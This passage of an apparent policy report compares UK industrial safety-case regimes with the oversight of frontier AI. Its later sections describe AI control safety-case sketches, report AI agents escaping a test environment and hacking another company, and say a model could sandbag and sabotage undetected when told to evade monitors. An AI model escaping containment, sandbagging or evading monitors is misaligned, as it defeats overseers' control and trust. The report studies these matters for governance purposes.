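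Suppose a prescribing program sometimes keeps one patient's allergies on the screen after a doctor opens another patient's record. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer might argue that the program clears the screen whenever a record closes, and support this with test results. Under DCB0160, a hospital would have to consider its own wards, where several doctors might share one computer and leave records open. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with safety training who works for the manufacturer or the hospital, has to approve each safety case. No outside body has to accept it before doctors use the software.

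The legal basis for the standards is the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally required NHS bodies only to "have regard" to them. Parliament voted in 2022 to replace this with a duty to comply. Neither version made it a crime to use software without a safety case. According to an analysis in BMJ Innovations, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

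Other laws cover part of the gap. NHS hospitals have no Crown immunity, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects them, can prosecute a provider whose unsafe care causes avoidable harm. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and can order products off the market. But the DCB standards also apply to systems that are not medical devices, including clerical ones, and for many of these, few legal powers apply until someone is hurt.

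### How much software has a safety case

In early 2025 a team led by the safety specialist Youssof Oskrochi and the doctor Elliott Roy-Highley sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many health IT systems each used and how many of those had the safety case reports that the two standards require. Of the 204 that replied, 178 gave full or partial figures, covering 14,747 deployments of digital technology.

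More than 10,000 of these deployments, about 70 per cent, had no documented safety assurance, Digital Health reported in *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. In the median organisation, 25.6 per cent of technologies had full assurance. Among trusts that run hospitals and other services, the figure was 24.5 per cent.

The figures are rough because organisations reported on themselves. Their system totals also varied so widely that they probably counted in different ways. A hospital that filed no report may still have tested its system thoroughly. But about a quarter of the organisations supplied no usable data, and those with the worst records may have found it hardest to answer. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) replied to one such request that it held no validated data and that clinical safety work was a small part of several people's jobs. The study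 left out general practice and adult social care, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*, so compliance there is unknown.

Even if the true rate of full assurance were double the reported one, half of the systems would lack something that the standards require.

### The warning about AI note-taking tools

The NHS has already had to deal with AI products being adopted faster than safety cases were written for them. One example is ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. If it leaves out an allergy or invents a symptom, the error can enter the patient's record and affect later treatment.

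In June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS organisations about tools that did not meet the standards. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* reports that clinicians were still using several of these tools widely and that many suppliers approaching the NHS had not complied with basic requirements. NHS England told organisations not to use non-compliant tools. SSLMCs, a body representing general practitioners, explained to its members that organisations had to complete a DCB0160 assessment and a data protection assessment before deploying any tool, and that a tool that summarised consultations needed at least the lowest class of medical device registration.

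NHS England warned in its letter that liability for a non-compliant tool would fall on the local trust, the general practice or the individual clinician (quoted in Patient Safety Learning, *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*, 2025). It threatened no penalty against the suppliers, who know the most about their products. The warning gives doctors a reason to be careful, but a doctor who buys such a tool has no right to inspect the supplier's tests and little ability to judge them.

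NHS England has since tried to make compliance easier to check. By March 2026 it had issued further guidance and published a list of 19 suppliers, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). In July it and the MHRA wrote to trusts about new MHRA guidance on when these tools count as medical devices (*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026). This probably matters more than the original warning, because a supplier whose product is a device answers to a regulator with statutory powers. However, manufacturers of devices in the lowest class generally declare their own compliance.

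The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to extend information standards to private suppliers of health IT, but with a sanction much like the one HSE uses against the Ministry of Defence. Ministers can ask a company that falls short to comply, and censure it publicly if it does not. No regulator is known to have begun routine enforcement of the two DCB standards.

### Two cases without a control group

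The Ministry of Defence obtained a complete, signed safety case that was wrong about the main danger, whereas most NHS organisations have no complete safety case. A comparison with the North Sea suggests that legal powers make the most difference to the NHS kind of failure. HSE had accepted a safety case for every offshore installation within three years of the first regulations, while most NHS organisations still lack complete cases after more than a decade of having standards. The comparison is unfair to hospitals, which run thousands of programs with part-time safety staff, while the few hundred offshore installations belong to wealthy companies. But the difference is large, and the ban on operating offshore without an accepted case probably explains part of it.

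Statutory powers may also improve the quality of the safety argument, but this is much less certain. Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod safety case because the aircraft had crashed. Nobody has examined the safety cases of military aircraft that did not crash with equal care, and some may be just as bad. The MAA's creation might have provided a test, but the ministry changed its staffing, guidance and aircraft in the same years, so the effects are hard to separate.

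Research on healthcare is also inconclusive. Sujan and colleagues (2016) noted a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool of regulatory oversight. Liberati and colleagues (2023) concluded that they have some potential in healthcare but might need changes before a regulator could rely on them. The freedom of information survey counted only documents, so it cannot show whether systems with full assurance harm fewer patients. A useful study could compare NHS software that the MHRA regulates as a medical device with similar software that it does not, and count incidents as well as documents.

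## The UK's arrangements for frontier AI

Official standards require English hospitals to have safety cases for their software, though nobody routinely checks that they do. Britain has no such standard for companies that build frontier AI. A developer can release a model to the British public without writing a safety case or letting the government test the model first. Most large developers do let the government test their models, but they do so by agreement and could stop.

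### What AISI does and on whose terms

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. They test models, for example by checking whether a model can break into a simulated company network, or by trying to get round the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests about biology. They tell the developer what they find and publish some of it.

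AISI's testing of models resembles an HSE inspector's test of how fast a shut-off valve closes. But HSE's assessment of a safety case ends in a decision to accept it or not. AISI makes no such decision, and no model needs its approval. In a 2024 account of its evaluations, AISI wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as safe.

AISI's access to models has been uncertain from the start. At the Bletchley summit, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. By May 2024, the Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access, according to a notice carried by Wired-Gov. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. It proposed no penalty beyond this publicity, which is roughly what HSE can impose on the Ministry of Defence through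 a Crown censure.

Access later improved. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told the Commons that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic over Mythos. However, "engaged" could mean anything from a month of testing to a few meetings.

In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from the King's gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, and AISI began evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By contrast, section 20 of the 1974 Act gives inspectors of factories and oil platforms a right of entry, so they do not have to negotiate access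 again for each new plant.

If a developer refused access, AISI could ask again or test the model after release like any other customer, and ministers could complain publicly or to the US government. If a developer gave access and then ignored AISI's findings, AISI could publish them or warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, but the developer would have no legal duty to respond.

### AISI's published work on safety cases

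AISI has done much of the early work on what a safety case for frontier AI might contain. In August 2024 Geoffrey Irving, one of its senior scientists, announced that AISI would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any at the time, with a focus on loss of control. AISI's researchers and outside colleagues then published several sketches, all for hypothetical systems.

The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets one out for cyber attacks. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, specifies how to run the tests, and argues that poor results indicate low risk. For example, if the model fails to find flaws in a practice network that a moderately skilled hacker could break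 into, that is evidence that it would not help such a hacker much. The argument no longer works once a model passes the tests.

A developer with a more capable model needs a different argument. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out confidential data. The developer assumes that the agent could be hostile and argues that monitoring and other controls would stop it. To get evidence, a red team (a group playing the attacker) builds models that try to steal data in a copy of the working environment. The argument depends on three claims: that the red team got the best attacks it could out of the model, that the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer estimated the real risk cautiously from the results.

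In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to argue that an agent would not try to sabotage its company's research. Their argument relies on training the agent through debates between AI systems, which are meant to reward honesty. It holds only if the agent has become good at debating, good debating implies honesty, the honesty lasts through deployment, and the setting tolerates occasional errors. The link between good debating and honesty is the hardest to support, and nobody yet knows how to establish it for a real system.

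A reviewer can use all three sketches to see where to look. Someone checking the control argument would want the red team's full records, including any successful attacks the developer left out of its summary. An offshore inspector can require a company to hand over such records. AISI can only ask for them, so a developer could give it a well-structured safety case whose weakest claim AISI could not check.

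### Britain's position on the five kinds of power

Nobody needs permission to train a frontier model in Britain, use it internally or release it, so there is no approval for a regulator to refuse or revoke. No official has a general power to order a developer to fix or withdraw a dangerous model. AISI cannot enter a developer's offices, demand documents or require an engineer to answer questions. A company and its directors commit no offence specific to frontier AI if they release a model they know to be dangerous. The false-statement offence in the 1974 Act would not cover a developer that misled AISI about its own test results.

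Other laws do apply to AI companies. Ofcom polices illegal content online, the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, and the MHRA covers some medical software. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended this reliance on sector regulators in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This approach works best where a harm falls clearly within one sector. If a model gives a patient bad medical advice, the MHRA may be able to intervene, but none of these bodies is responsible for deciding whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen.

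In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute sees merit in the sector approach but warns that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical knowledge for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law as "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate it, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It also found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. NHS England's warning about AI note-taking tools fits this pattern because it left liability with trusts and doctors.

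The 1974 Act might in theory cover frontier AI developers such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Section 3 requires an employer to protect people it does not employ from the risks of its activities. HSE is not known to have used the section against an AI developer, and the work would be unfamiliar to its inspectors because a trained model is a very large file of numbers.

### The frontier AI bill that ministers never introduced

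In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for legislation, the new Labour government promised only to seek appropriate legislation. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a bill would make the developers' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

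The bill would have compelled developers to hand over their models for testing before release. This would have given Britain the power to inspect, the third of the five kinds of power, but probably little of the others. A developer could still have released its model whatever AISI's tests found.

In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. The plan lapsed while Keir Starmer was prime minister, and the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one member complained that "wait and see" had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

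Pressure on ministers grew after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked another company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what companies had to report about such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

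### The October amendment to the cyber bill

Ministers had no AI bill to amend, but they did have the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that make operators of essential services, such as hospitals, power networks and water companies, protect their computer systems. It extends those rules to data centres, to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and to suppliers that a regulator designates as "critical", according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It also widens the duty to report incidents and strengthens the regulators' enforcement powers. Much of this needs secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) before it takes effect.

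At first it was unclear whether the bill would apply to AI companies. In August 2026 Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products to its definition of a digital service to find out whether the definition already covered large language models, as the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) explains. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) described other proposals from that month. One would let the government order essential services to stop using technology from suppliers that threatened national security. Another would require companies to prove that their regulated AI services could neither carry out nor support attacks, which would in effect mean writing a safety case for one kind of risk.

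On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that it would consider using the bill to deal with AI systems that evade human control, and look at how to identify and report near misses. In its press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), it promised to work out the details with parliamentarians and the operators that would have to carry them out. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government presented it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

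*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the clause, which it opposes. According to Smith, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Companies that refused could face sanctions. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if the model was open-weight and anyone could download it. Smith objected that Parliament would have only about one day to examine these powers. That is a fair complaint given how broad they are, whether or not they are justified.

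The number of developers the clause would cover depends on who counts as a critical supplier. In the bill as introduced in November 2025, a regulator could designate a company only if it supplied an essential service or another regulated company directly, and if an incident affecting it could cause serious disruption. A developer that sold an AI agent to a power network would probably meet this test, but it is less clear whether a developer would if the network's engineers had downloaded its free model.

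As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a developer with a turnover of £20 billion, 4 per cent is £800 million, which is 80 times the largest fine imposed after any British railway accident. How far these limits would apply to AI developers will probably depend on the secondary legislation. The fines are civil penalties, so a developer would not get a criminal record, and its directors would not face the risk of prison that they do under section 37 of the 1974 Act.

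If the power network used an AI agent to install software updates, the clause as Smith describes it would let officials test whether an outsider could trick the agent into switching off a substation, and penalise the developer for refusing to cooperate. The clause would be of little use if the same developer were about to release a model that gives competent help with making a pathogen, because that danger has nothing to do with the network's computers. The clause also seems not to require the developer to get anyone's permission before releasing either model.

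Narayan had explained the bill's narrow scope in an earlier debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. The government had chosen to keep the focus of the existing rules, which had always concentrated on essential services because the failure of their systems could threaten lives. Parliamentary procedure probably mattered too, because an amendment has to fall within the subject of its bill. Ministers who wanted to get powers over AI quickly therefore had to attach them to the security of networks.

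The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, most of its new powers will be unusable until the secondary legislation is in place.

### Guardrails for growth

On 13 October, six days before the government tabled its amendment, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, saying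 that companies must not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks later. The committee praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but pointed out that it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. It found that such cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI considers a model dangerous but its developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails.

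The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework. Six of them correspond closely to powers or duties that already exist in the industrial regimes:

| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest equivalent in the industrial regimes |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to gain access to models | Inspectors' right to enter, test and take samples under the 1974 Act |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The independent verifier of safety-critical equipment offshore |
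| Too little control over training, internal use and containment | Nuclear licence conditions on construction and commissioning |
| No safety evidence before release | The offshore safety case, due six months before production starts |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | The duty to report dangerous occurrences at work |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Prohibition notices, and nuclear directions to shut down |

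These six gaps depend on each other much as the five kinds of power do, so closing only one or two might achieve little. A rule about releases could not close the gap on training and internal use. A developer may run its most capable model inside the company for months before releasing it to the public, and the AI agents that have escaped so far got out of test environments. Similarly, a nuclear licence applies from construction because a reactor can cause harm before it sells any electricity.

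The committee also found that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and concluded that a government accountable to Parliament must make those decisions. They should probably come first, because an AI regulator could not reject a safety case for showing too much risk until someone had set a limit. HSE has a stated limit on the risk it will normally tolerate for an offshore worker.

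The three other gaps concern models that nobody can recall once released, compensation for people who are harmed, and protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten concerns executives' personal liability. The committee suggests making it a crime to misuse a model to cause harm, but this would mainly affect users. It also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the general duties in the 1974 Act. This might be more useful than a long list of specific rules, because a court could apply it to dangers that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law.

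The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. A good argument for this is that developers show AISI their unreleased models and discuss the models' weaknesses partly because AISI cannot punish them, and some would become more guarded if it could fine them. But few people can test a frontier model well, and two public bodies would compete for them. The regulator would probably have to rely on AISI's tests, and developers would soon realise that whatever they told AISI might reach the regulator anyway. ONR and HSE manage to combine advice with enforcement, so a single body might work.

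### The minister and the mills

The government's argument for acting is stronger than its proposals. In his October statement to Parliament, Narayan said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their products. He began a speech at Imperial College London the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), with the child workers of the Industrial Revolution. He said that Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but that the laws achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

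Narayan used the story to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and presented AISI as one of them. The history only partly supports him. The 1833 Act gave its four inspectors, who were far too few for the work, the right to enter any mill, question people under oath, make rules and fine owners who broke the law. AISI has none of these powers, though it has 25 times as many specialists as there were inspectors.

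The speech was closer to an appeal than to a plan for enforcement. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But in a message that the Cabinet Office published that day, he could only tell developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. An HSE inspector who concluded that the risks of an oil platform were not adequately controlled would issue a prohibition notice.

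### Would binding rules cost Britain access?

On 6 December Reynolds set out the main objection to going further. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*), and he rejected a law requiring independent tests (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). The most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and he said it "would be counterproductive" if a British law led their makers to withhold them (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). The government had not yet formally replied to the business committee, whose report was less than three weeks old.

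Losing access would do real damage. Two government pilots had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Attackers would have an advantage if their models were better than the defenders'. The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. It also accepts Reynolds's point about jurisdiction, because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

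The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has some evidence on how likely developers are to withhold models. It compared releases in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. Smith, who shares Reynolds's worry, reports its main result, which is that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

These figures give the objection only modest support. Britain had no frontier AI law, yet 7 in every 100 releases still arrived there late or not at all, so developers must have had other reasons, perhaps including data protection law or commercial priorities. The EU has binding rules for these models, and its figure is higher, at about 11 in 100. If a similar British law had raised the British rate to the EU's, about 89 in 100 releases would still have arrived with no delay relative to the United States.

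The comparison could also understate the risk. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company might accept rules to reach the European market but not the British one. The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so their effect may not yet appear in the numbers. A count of releases also treats a minor update the same as a major new model, and a two-week delay the same as a complete refusal. On the other hand, the EU's figure reflects all its technology laws, so some of the extra delays may have nothing to do with AI safety.

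Reynolds's argument also assumes that Britain keeps its access by not legislating. But ministers had just spent weeks persuading developers and the US government to let AISI keep testing models before release, even though Britain had not legislated. Access that depends on goodwill can disappear for reasons unrelated to British regulation. It is also unclear how the objection fits the government's own amendment, which allows officials to inspect and test any developer whose model a British power company uses. If a duty to submit to testing would drive developers away, this clause might too.

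The objection is strongest against a power to refuse release. When HSE keeps a platform shut, the operator bears most of the financial loss. If a British regulator blocked a frontier model, an American developer would lose a small part of its worldwide sales, while British hospitals, companies and cyber defenders would lose access to the model. Like ONR at Sellafield, the regulator would hold a power it could not use lightly, because using it would hurt the public. It could also do little about copies of an open-weight model already in circulation.

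The large developers mostly give AISI access before release already, so a legal duty to do so would add little to their burden. It would also bind developers that refuse access or might later withdraw it. Britain could also direct some orders at users instead of developers, as in the August proposal to make essential services stop using risky technology. A hospital or power network cannot leave the country to avoid an order, and the model would remain available to everyone else.

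## Safety cases that AI companies write under their own policies

No British law requires a frontier developer to write a safety case, but in their safety frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each promised to produce something similar. These policies explain how the companies will assess and limit severe risks from their models. At all three, people inside the company that wants to release the model normally decide whether the safety argument is good enough.

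### Who writes, reviews and approves

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of runaway automated research than earlier ones. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A Risk Report contains most of what a safety case does. In it, Anthropic describes the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

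Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead with development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that rival models would pose much of the risk anyway.

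Outside review is compulsory if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees almost everything and can publish its criticisms. But it has 30 days to comment, so its verdict may arrive after the chief executive has approved the report. The policy also does not oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model if the verdict is bad. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the substance. Haddon-Cave criticised the same limitation in the audits of military safety cases.

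Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, before releasing each frontier model. If the group finds that the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, staff must also send a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

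The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting them, although the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI commissions outside tests when it thinks a model warrants them and suitable testers are available. Under the framework's strongest sanction, which resembles a prohibition notice but is self-imposed, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

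In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to its policies, having written it to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under this framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might invalidate that justification.

Google DeepMind's policy uses the term "safety case". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a listed level of dangerous capability needs a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before external release. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) objects that the company relies on its own AGI Safety Council to review how it implements the framework. The paper also points out that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limitations, despite having promised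 to report such information publicly.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was public by 7 August, when OpenAI referred to it in an announcement about another model. On 18 August OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and promised a technical report.

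Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

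OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI was protecting the public less well from its own research than from its customers' use of the models.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Official investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic followed. Britain does not require developers to report such incidents, so a company that discovers an escape can largely decide what the British public learns about it and when.

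### Astra and the steps of an offshore safety case

OpenAI's August announcement was about GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and restarted the large training run on 28 August.

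On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating. Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's published reasoning has the outline of a safety case. OpenAI argues that criminals will not get serious help from Astra, because the model refuses harmful requests, other software blocks many of those that get through, and only approved users can reach its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also argues that Astra will not attack anyone on its own initiative, because it was trained to respect limits and a monitoring system can stop suspicious actions.

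The evidence includes a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also built tests, based on the July incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

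The monitoring looks like the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

OpenAI answered that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. That is evidence that the training worked, but the monitoring matters most if the training has failed. An HSE assessor could ask how often Astra may evade the monitors before the safety argument fails, and withhold acceptance until OpenAI answered. Neither of OpenAI's September posts states such a limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of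 assurance, and so were not much of a commitment.

The table follows Astra through the steps that an offshore operator would face, using OpenAI's frameworks for the internal ones.

| Step | Offshore platform | Astra | Who decided in Astra's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | To the regulator, at least six months before production | To OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; public summary two days before release | OpenAI |
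| Outside review | The regulator's assessors and an independent verifier | Outside testers tried to get round the safeguards | Outsiders had a say but no veto |
| Acceptance | The regulator | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI |
| Conformity | Breaking the procedures in the case is an offence | OpenAI's own monitoring, with outside assessors from November | OpenAI; outsiders had a say later |
| Revision | Material changes need acceptance | OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report | OpenAI |

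The November assessors come from four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, and the arrangement has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They could eventually do some of the work of an offshore verifier. But they work at OpenAI's invitation, and they started more than ten weeks after Astra's release.

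Whether OpenAI kept to its own framework is debatable. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but no update is known to have appeared before Astra's release. Some training of Astra also continued under tighter controls after 7 August, despite the rule about halting development at the Critical level. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that it had set new security requirements by the time it did. Under the framework, OpenAI itself decides whether that reply is good enough.

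### How the promise to pause changed

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the changelog for the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic described this as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". By March 2025 the commitment already had an exception. Ayobami pointed out a footnote that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or came close to passing, a danger threshold without adequate safeguards.

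Anthropic dropped the general commitment on 24 February 2026. It now recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has a clear lead over competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their level of safety. Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

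Anthropic's stated reason is that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It accepted that this had not happened yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, argued that the policy had never been an unconditional promise to pause, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

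OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic also records several smaller changes in its policy:

| Date | Before | After | Stated reason |
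|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at intervals of up to three months | Up to six months | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Reconsider all the danger thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | The models covered did not warrant the protection |
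| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the unredacted Risk Report | At least 200 employees see it | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely |

These reasons are plausible, and other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But in October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of tests after finishing one round three days past its own deadline.

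An industrial duty holder can rewrite its safety case, but it cannot change the law that requires one. EDF, for example, could not restart its cracked reactor at Hunterston until it had satisfied the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can change the policy under which the company writes its safety cases. It must first consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect.

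Even facts about a company's internal safety checks can be hard to establish from outside. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. An ONR inspector who wanted to know whether a licensee's nuclear safety committee still existed could demand the records.

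### The companies' case

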